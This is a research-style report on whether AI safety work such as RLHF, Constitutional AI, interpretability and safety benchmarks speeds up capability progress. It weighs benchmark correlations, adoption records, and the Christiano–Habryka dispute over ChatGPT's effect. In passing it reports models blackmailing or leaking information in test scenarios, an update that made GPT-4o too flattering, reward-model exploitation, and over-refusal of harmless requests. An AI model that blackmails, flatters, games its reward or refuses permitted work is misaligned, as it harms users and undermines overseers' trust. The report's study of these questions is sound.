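Some of the labels in the table overstate what the benchmarks measure. GPQA and QuALITY are question-answering tests that researchers use as material for experiments on scalable oversight. These experiments should measure whether a judge who could not answer alone reaches the right answer with help. A model's own score on the questions is something else, and it unsurprisingly correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work. They may be right, but these two correlations are weak evidence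 for that conclusion.

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, anomaly detection and trojans because these had no well-established benchmarks. Their method could not rank governance or weight security, because these are not properties of a model's answers. The study therefore provides no evidence about most of the areas that people place at the bottom of the ranking, or about interpretability, where they disagree most.

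### Measuring a method before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a more direct test in 2022. A researcher applies a safety method to a model and measures the change in safety, for instance in how well the model flags unfamiliar images. The researcher then measures the change in something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the points an agent wins in Atari games. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the model after treatment, and $s$ and $c$ are the safety and capability measures, the two results are

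$$\Delta s = s(M') - s(M), \qquad \Delta c = c(M') - c(M).$$

In the three-model picture, a method that produces model B has a positive $\Delta s$ and a $\Delta c$ near zero, while for a method that produces model C both are positive. Here $\Delta c$ measures the externality itself, at least within the treated model.

Their results on anomaly detection show how much the two approaches can disagree. Among ordinary image classifiers, detection improves with accuracy, but some methods improve detection without substantially changing accuracy. A funder who avoided the area because of that correlation would have rejected work with almost no effect on capabilities.

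The two measurements can also be combined to separate a method's own contribution from the safety gain that ordinary progress would have brought. If safety scores usually rise by $b$ points for each extra point of capability, a method that raises safety by $\Delta s$ and capability by $\Delta c$ adds roughly $\Delta s - b\,\Delta c$ beyond that default. As an invented example, suppose $b$ is 0.5 and a new method raises anomaly detection by 3 points and accuracy by 4. Ordinary progress would have brought 2 of the 3 detection points, so the method adds 1. A method that raised detection by 3 points and left accuracy unchanged would add all 3. A real estimate of $b$ would depend on the models used to calculate it.

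The before-and-after test can miss a gain in a skill the researcher did not measure. It also leaves out knowledge spillovers and the deployment effect, as does the three-model picture.

Ren and colleagues' more practical objection is that researchers do not reliably keep to such comparisons. Early work on image corruption, such as blur and noise, used measures that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later work increasingly used measures that did not. Researchers in anomaly detection have been more consistent about holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does. That would help with published leaderboards, but a funder can get most of the benefit by asking each applicant for both numbers.

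### Do the results hold for newer models?

All the language models in the main analysis had open weights and were released by 2024. Ren and colleagues scored GPT-4o separately and found it clearly ahead of the rest, so their main sample lacked the most capable models of the time.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable or barely separated the models, and correlated the remaining 48 with one another. They did not compute one overall capability score, but they found a similar pattern. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks that carry the same label. The correlation with capability is strongly negative for privacy and for unsafe behaviour,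 a category that includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. Ren and colleagues found much the same for those two tests. The findings of Desai and colleagues held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

For each pair of benchmarks, they also tested whether one underlying ability could predict which questions a model would get right, or whether using a separate ability for each benchmark improved the prediction. A second ability helped no more when they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability test than when they paired two capability tests.

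Refusal scores were the clearest exception, since they do not follow capability as ethics scores do. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. That would not advance capabilities, and it would do little for safety. Ren and colleagues likewise caution that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

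Another problem, raised by Desai and colleagues, is that a benchmark's correlations depend partly on how it is scored. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge resemble one another more than benchmarks on the same subject do. A multiple-choice refusal test behaved like other multiple-choice tests and unlike the other refusal tests. All twelve of Ren and colleagues' capability tests have answers that a program can check, so scoring may explain part of the difference between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests. It cannot explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses a language model as judge and still has a high correlation.

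The results are less settled for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The same answers from the same 20 models correlated with MMLU at 0.71 when scored by average success on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when scored just by the safe records that a model correctly judged safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the sample contained only nine models.

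Wang and colleagues also at first found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so claims about safety and capability that rest on a handful of models deserve little weight.

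They also looked at how models behave in fictional scenarios that tempt them to blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour among 21 models, which shrank to −0.16 when they extended the sample to 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. These estimates are too uncertain to show that either correlation changed. Both jailbreak correlations are positive, whereas Ren and colleagues found a negative one for chat models. One would expect this difference if developers had put more safety training into their better models.

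*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, which it uses to measure general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the worst safety results, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much less prone to dangerous behaviour. Ren and colleagues had tested LMArena as a safety benchmark under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena.

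On the newer evidence, scores on benchmarks that test knowledge still follow capability closely, whatever the benchmarks are called. For benchmarks that test behaviour, the answer depends on which behaviour is tested, how it is scored, which models are sampled and who trained them. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, sizeable differences in safety remained between developers. We can't tell from their data whether the methods behind the safer models also made those models more capable. That would require testing models before and after the methods are applied.

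## Can we trace safety papers into capability research and products?

Before-and-after tests leave out knowledge spillovers, so measuring them requires tracing who else used a method after it was published.

### Records of adoption

The table lists the main records an investigator could use. A model report describes how a developer built a model, and a system card describes the model's tests and safeguards.

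| Record | What it can detect | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Public acknowledgement of a paper | Uncited use, secret laboratory work, courtesy citations |
| The sentence around a citation | Whether the citing authors used the method or only mentioned it | Uncited use, secret work, errors in sorting |
| Similar wording | Use without a citation | The difference between borrowing an idea and having it independently |
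| Model reports and system cards | Methods that a developer says went into a model | Methods the developer leaves out, and how much each one helped |
| Code | Reuse of a particular program | Private code, and methods that engineers rewrite from scratch |
| Patents | Commercial interest in an invention | Trade secrets, recent work, background citations |
| Staff moves | A route for unwritten know-how | What each person brought along |

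Citations are hard to interpret. A researcher may cite a safety paper after building on its method, or just because readers expect to see it in the introduction. As a loose parallel, *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) looked at scientific papers that cite patents and found that most of those citations were neutral background mentions.

Software is not yet good at identifying why one paper cites another. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, tried to do this by searching for words such as "extension" and "use". They gave up, partly because they had no reliable set of correct answers to check their results against.

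A method can also become so common that people stop treating it as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from 323 documented events, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard practice. A search for only papers labelled "safety" would miss most of that growth.

Similar wording can reveal some uncited use. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), an economics study, uses an index of how closely engineering articles resemble earlier patents. An article with a 1 per cent higher index was 2.8 per cent more likely to cite a patent, so the index seems to track real flows of knowledge. But two groups that reach the same idea independently will also write similar papers.

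Secrecy is harder to overcome. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that publishing safety research could help a company's competitors if it also makes AI systems more capable. Companies therefore have most reason to withhold the safety work that most advances capabilities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

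Staff who move between organisations can take unpublished methods with them. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers co-written by companies and universities, but they note that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. A map of co-authorship would miss most of the methods shared this way.

### What the large studies measure

No published study appears to measure how much capability research draws on safety research. Bibliometric studies, which analyse large sets of publications, mostly count safety papers or track flows other than the one from safety to capability research. They go back at least to 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic found in *AI safety* that safety research had increased significantly from 2015.

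The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. These articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The higher average shows that people notice safety research, but the citations could come from other safety researchers.

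ETO had staff label articles by hand, then used those labels and a set of keyword rules to develop a classifier for the rest. ETO's definition of safety research is broad, but papers are less likely to count if they present benchmark gains as important evidence of their value or if they are about policy. Both choices are reasonable for a map of safety research, but they exclude some of the work that most obviously advances capabilities and much of the work that people rank as advancing them least.

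Counts by company depend heavily on the database. ETO's *AI safety* ranks leading companies by number of articles from 2019 to 2024. Microsoft has 326, the engineering company Robert Bosch has 93, and Baidu is tenth with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are both outside the top ten, yet Strauss and colleagues found that each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six leading American universities they examined.

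Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and those six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got part of the credit. Their main database, OpenAlex, held no Anthropic papers, so they also collected research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites.

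Even then, they seem to have missed OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they counted had 17,709 citations in total, so omitting one paper can change how influential a whole company appears. They also left out system cards, which are among the few public documents that might show a method being used in a product.

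Delaney and colleagues used a narrower sample of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness and 9 were about safety evaluations. These figures measure what the companies published, but not who used the results.

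All these studies depend on someone deciding which papers to label as safety research. Ren and colleagues warn that people often apply the label by default to anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. A study that did this would count some mislabeled capability research as spillover from safety research.

Other studies come closer to measuring how ideas move between fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds 83.1 per cent homophily, meaning that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with others in their own field. A similar map could show how closely safety and capability researchers work together, but not which way ideas travel between them.

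*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines the opposite direction, how much safety research depends on capability progress. Its author used a language model to score 477 papers and posts by how far their main result depended on the most capable models of the time. Only 2.7 per cent needed such a model, while stronger models materially helped another 32.9 per cent. The author calls the results descriptive and does not claim to have measured the causal effect of capability progress.

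Septiandri and colleagues come closest to studying how safety research moves into practice. They used software to find 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. They dropped "robustness" as a search term because AI researchers use the word too broadly, and did not cover alignment as a separate topic.

Patents cited 97 of these papers (about 6 per cent), and 860 (about 49 per cent) had a link to a code repository. This difference is less informative than it looks, because a repository may contain only the authors' own code. Septiandri and colleagues put the usual delay at about a year for code and more than eight years for patents, so it would be too early to learn much from patents about methods from 2022.

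They also say that responsible-AI research reaches patents or code less often than other AI research, but their figures do not support this. About half of the responsible-AI papers reach patents or code, compared with 16.9 per cent of papers in computer vision and 18.7 per cent in language processing. In any case, a patent or program may use a privacy method without making any AI system more capable.

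### Following Constitutional AI

A single method is easier to trace. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., December 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles in ordinary language and used a language model to apply them.

Their method has two stages. In the first, they gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. The model criticised its own answer in light of one of the principles, rewrote it, and repeated this with other principles. They then trained a model on the final rewrites.

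In the second stage, this newly trained model produced pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then continued as in RLHF. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Human raters found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback. Besides reducing harm, Bai and colleagues had two aims that were commercially valuable from the start. They wanted an assistant that would engage with controversial questions and explain its objections, where an earlier Anthropic assistant had often refused to answer. They also wanted to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed the training objective.

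The first step outside Anthropic is well documented. In September 2023, researchers at Google released a direct comparison of AI and human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) credits Bai and colleagues with introducing the technique it studies, so this is clearly more than a courtesy citation. It tests the technique on summarising text and helpful conversation as well as harmlessness.

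Lee and colleagues took AI feedback beyond its original purpose by using AI labels for helpfulness, for which Bai and colleagues had kept human labels. AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on all three tasks. It could also improve a model when an identical copy of that model produced the labels, so the gain did not depend on a stronger teacher model.

Later reviews include the method among general tools for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as a cheaper way to get preference data when human labels are scarce or costly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it similarly and cites Constitutional AI as an influential example.

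Other developers probably also used the method in models they released, but this is inferred from the fact that Google researchers had studied it, it was cheap, and anyone in the field could read about it. A model report that named AI feedback and explained which human labels it had replaced would be much better evidence. Which labels it replaced matters because a company that used the method only to teach refusals would have adopted it for safety, as Bai and colleagues intended.

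The claim that the method made those products more capable is also an inference. Matching human feedback at a lower cost saves money, which could bring the next model sooner, but it does not by itself produce a better model. Some evidence suggests the method can also reduce quality. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a finding that basic AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led other researchers to combine it with human feedback. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of project ideas aimed partly at capability researchers, treats Constitutional AI as a success for safety and raises the question of how to extend it to quality.

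### Would developers have found it anyway?

A model report that filled the gap would show that a developer had used AI feedback, but not that the developer would have progressed more slowly if Bai and colleagues had never published. That depends on how soon someone else would have found the same method or one that worked as well.

Suppose a method speeds up a developer's progress by a fraction $g$, and that without the paper an equally good substitute would have appeared $L$ years later. The developer pulls ahead during those $L$ years, and after that it would have moved at the same faster rate either way. The paper therefore brings later progress forward by

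$$\Delta t = \frac{gL}{1+g}$$

years. If the method speeds up progress by 20 per cent and the substitute would have taken six months, the paper brings progress forward by one month. If the substitute would have taken five years, it brings progress forward by ten months. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same record of adoption could go with a small externality or a large one. Adoption might tell us something about $g$, but it tells us almost nothing about $L$.

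The best evidence about $L$ would be independent discovery. If another laboratory was already training models on AI labels before it learned of Anthropic's work, the substitute was probably close. An investigator could look for dated experiments, code or patent applications. They would also need to check whether the two groups had shared staff or discussed the idea, since similar papers from people who had been in contact are much weaker evidence.

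The time before a rival method appeared would help too, but it could mislead. Once a good method is public, other researchers have less reason to look for a substitute, so the wait may be longer than it would have been without the paper. A competitor may also have had its own version all along and kept it secret. The substitute must also do the same job. For example, rewarding a model for answers that a program can check avoids human labels in mathematics but doesn't help much with judging whether a conversation was harmful.

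Indirect evidence suggests that another group would have developed something like Constitutional AI fairly soon. Every developer that used RLHF had to pay for human labels, which gave it a reason to look for something cheaper. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF already used a model to supply the reward during training, although that model had learned from human judgments, and they cite other recent work on using language models to find each other's faults. The GRAPE paper calls replacing the human with an AI the most straightforward solution to RLHF's reliance on human labellers. But many ideas look straightforward once someone has shown that they work, and none of this shows that another group had tried AI feedback before December 2022.

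## Did preference learning speed up AI development?

Constitutional AI is a variant of RLHF, which people have argued about for longer. A 2017 experiment applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. People who dispute RLHF's effect mostly agree that it made language models more useful, but they disagree about how much sooner useful models arrived because safety researchers worked on it.

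### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so someone has to define that reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that should scramble an egg, because a simple formula often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with human judgment and linked the difficulty of defining rewards to the worry that AI systems' objectives may not match human values.

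A person cannot score every action, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The method therefore trains a second network to stand in for the person:

1. The agent acts. A contractor watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it earns more of the predicted reward. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips for step 1.

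If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of $r_1$ and $r_2$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If the first clip leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that the person will pick it is 73 per cent, and if it leads by 2 points, the chance is 88 per cent. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices that people made.

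Contractors gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and no task needed more than about five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe at OpenAI to GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text from the internet and did not reliably do what users asked. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model was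 called InstructGPT.

The raters could not reward obedience without also rewarding competence. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and one answer politely supplies code that crashes while another supplies code that works, almost any rater will prefer the second. The reward model therefore learns to favour working code, and the last stage of training teaches the language model to produce it. The choice of prompts added to this effect. Most came from people trying out OpenAI's models, so the raters were judging the kind of work that customers wanted done. About 69 per cent of the ranked prompts asked for a piece of writing, an answer to an open question or brainstorming.

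### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

Some of the gains were in safety. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement in bias.

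People saw the commercial value of RLHF at once. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written around the time of the release, argued that even readers who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a model had matched another with about a hundred times as many parameters. Raters liked the two models' outputs about equally, but the smaller model could not necessarily do everything the larger one could. RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

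InstructGPT is therefore hard to match to one of the three models. By test scores alone, it looks like model B or slightly worse. But it is clearly model C if helpfulness and following instructions count as general capabilities, as they do in Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire.

A small group at OpenAI took RLHF from the first experiments to a product. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that a mid-2017 prototype with a language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a team that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up made the method look ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to products, which led to InstructGPT.

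OpenAI next offered developers text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning against a reward model. A few days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and they could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet app.

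### Was RLHF responsible for ChatGPT?

Hendrycks thinks the OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT was instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. ChatGPT then made Google much more competitive in AI and drew many billions of dollars into efforts to build AGI. In this report's terms, a knowledge spillover inside OpenAI led to an earlier product, which had an enormous attention effect.

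Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar case in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought it gave developers finer control than imitation does, especially over controversial statements, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Anthropic was the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system, and he did not count it as independent evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

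Christiano replies that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He puts more weight on the chat format, on how easily people could try ChatGPT, and on improvements to the underlying model since GPT-3. The public had not noticed how good language models already were, and he expected people to notice soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Christiano therefore objects more to the release of ChatGPT than to the research behind it. In his exchange with Hendrycks, he pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without causing a stir, although it believed public demonstrations would help it raise money. He would rather people criticised a laboratory for deliberately creating hype than criticised safety researchers for making products more viable.

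The InstructGPT results count against the claim that imitation would have done nearly as well. Raters preferred the final model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to a baseline trained only on demonstrations 73.4 per cent of the time. The 2017 formula converts these rates into leads of about 1.7 and 1.0 points. By this rough estimate, the stages that used rankings supplied somewhat more than half of the improvement over GPT-3. The estimate assumes that the raters' preferences are additive on this scale, which they may not be.

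Christiano had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, that suggested a real but modest difference. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning step mattered less than people thought. But text-davinci-002 was also a product of preference learning, because it had learned from human judgments of which outputs were better. We therefore can't infer from the comparison how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without such judgments.

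Averages may also miss what decides whether a company releases a product. One participant in the discussion suspected that RLHF does less to improve good answers than to prevent bad ones. Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious for its aggressive replies in early 2023, confirmed this, but he relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not. Bing also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it, so it is a poor test of what RLHF contributed.

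### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano expected other people to adopt RLHF once it mattered commercially, unless some cruder method worked just as well. He thinks John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good for ChatGPT in any case. *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Habryka answers that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

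Another critic objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too. Christiano accepts that the argument applies to the benefits as well as the harms. Early research brings both forward, so they should be compared over the time gained.

He wanted that time for harder problems. RLHF fails when people cannot judge an answer, and he hoped to build methods on top of it that would help them judge. But most of the follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3. He had expected some of it to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have studied something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

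Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF would gain less time than it seems, because people would underestimate AI for longer, spend less on it, and then catch up abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He would prefer gradual growth because he expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to dangerous. His argument is weaker if governments or companies could use the delay to agree on limits. One reader also replied that people could decide not to rush later.

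He thinks safety-minded people sped up AI much more by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. They were trying to produce a big advance in capabilities, so the speedup was not a side effect.

### Days, weeks or months?

Habryka started the argument over numbers by guessing that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable, partly because many other things had affected investment, from graphics chips to Google's decisions. He thought that if each had an effect that large, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

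Habryka then explained that he meant a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including what companies such as Google spent internally. He guessed that successful products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation between years, so $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that.

Christiano replied that $10 billion was a 2 to 5 per cent increase in the total, and that he was probably happy to agree. He also corrected his own objection, noting that the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their effect sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, then 100 independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, because $\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$.

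The dispute then moved from dollars to weeks. The table gives their guesses about how much sooner AGI would arrive.

| Cause | Who made the guess | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2 to 5 per cent more investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2 to 5 per cent more investment overall | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
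| The release of ChatGPT, all effects | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT, all effects | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano gave no formula, but his numbers fit a simple one. Suppose the pace of progress grows with investment raised to a power $\alpha$. An increase by a small fraction $x$ that lasts for $T$ years then brings later progress forward by about

$$\Delta t \approx \alpha x T$$

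years. He told Hendrycks that 10 per cent more people working on capabilities might speed up progress by 3 per cent, because they would get in one another's way and computing power matters too. That makes $\alpha$ about 0.3. If money behaves like people, 2 to 5 per cent more investment for one year brings AGI forward by roughly two to six days. To get one to two weeks, the increase would have to last for several years.

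Habryka thought the $10 billion did more harm per dollar than average, and guessed three to five times as much, because more of it went directly to building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate assumes that the money led to more investment overall and that ChatGPT had a small chance of making a huge difference to competition between companies. He also worried about the number of companies in the race, and thought regulation would be harder with both Google and Microsoft fully committed.

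None of these figures isolates RLHF's effect. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would mean it accounted for at least four to eight weeks of the speedup. If Christiano's estimate for the release is right and imitation would have worked almost as well, RLHF accounted for a few days at most.

The inputs are also guesses. A commenter who found Habryka's investment figures inflated put the major companies' spending at about $50 billion. If that were the total, an extra $10 billion would be a 20 per cent increase, but a 2 to 5 per cent increase from ChatGPT would be only $1 billion to $2.5 billion. Preference learning probably brought useful chatbots to market sooner, but the evidence does not show that it brought AGI forward by more than a few weeks. The largest estimates depend on ChatGPT's effect on competition, which is the hardest effect to attribute to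 a training method.

### Does preference training still add ability?

The 2017 agents started with no skills, so they gained all their abilities from training on people's comparisons, but GPT-3 had already learned a great deal before anyone ranked its answers. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although its training contained few examples of either. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it had generalised the idea of following instructions. GPT-3 probably already had much of the skill needed, since it could do the same tasks with more careful prompting.

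OpenAI made a more direct comparison in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. These exams test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show an improvement in writing a useful report or sticking to a long task.

Since then, developers have found a more powerful way to improve reasoning, which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in January 2025. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition without any preference training. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek also used reward models trained on preferences to make it more helpful and less harmful in general conversation. DeepSeek kept this training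 short because longer training could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

In a recipe like this, most of the gain in mathematics and programming comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and preference learning is used for conversations that can't be checked this way. Preference learning therefore adds less to general capabilities than one might expect from the history of ChatGPT, but it still makes a model easier to sell.

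Researchers also disagree about whether training on checkable tasks creates new ability, though this matters little to a customer who wants the right answer on the first attempt. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in April 2025 that trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions easier to find. A team at Nvidia reported the following month that longer training let a model solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

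More preference training does not always make a better product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

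## Does interpretability research make models more capable?

Christiano disagreed with Hendrycks's 2022 judgment that interpretability had no effect on capabilities. He thought the effect was often far from zero, especially for work that really explains what a model does internally. Hendrycks answered that he could not name a state-of-the-art model that interpretability had made more accurate. Another participant in their exchange expected interpretability to inspire better architectures (the designs that determine how a network's parts connect) and pointed to H3, a language-model design from December 2022.

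Hendrycks overlooked an older case, which *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) puts first among the field's successes. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to display the image patterns that activate each layer of a classifier. They applied it to AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, and saw that its first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They gave that layer smaller filters and had it sample the image more densely. The share of photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from about 18 per cent to 16.5 per cent. This shows that looking inside a model can help researchers make the next one better, though it was not a capability externality, because Zeiler and Fergus were not doing safety research.

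### Routes from understanding to capability

There are at least five ways this could happen:

- Researchers who understand a mechanism can design an architecture around it.
- They can find a fault in a model's internal workings and fix it.
- They can estimate how each training example affects the model and choose better data.
- They can use a signal from inside the model as a reward during training.
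- They can find wasted computation and make training or use cheaper.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan looked for cases where interpretability research had advanced capabilities in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a post prompted partly by the H3 paper. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They did find two capability papers, H3 and a successor, Hyena, whose authors confirmed that an interpretability result had been a core motivation.

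### What H3 took from interpretability

The result concerned induction heads, which are components of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies whatever came next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this mechanism might explain most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

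Transformers process text with attention, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model (SSM) instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token, so the computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the text's length. But SSMs were worse at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why.

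In the induction head task, a string of random letters contains a special symbol. When the symbol reappears at the end, the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a single "a", and must answer "2". Two existing SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on both tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer that could do them.

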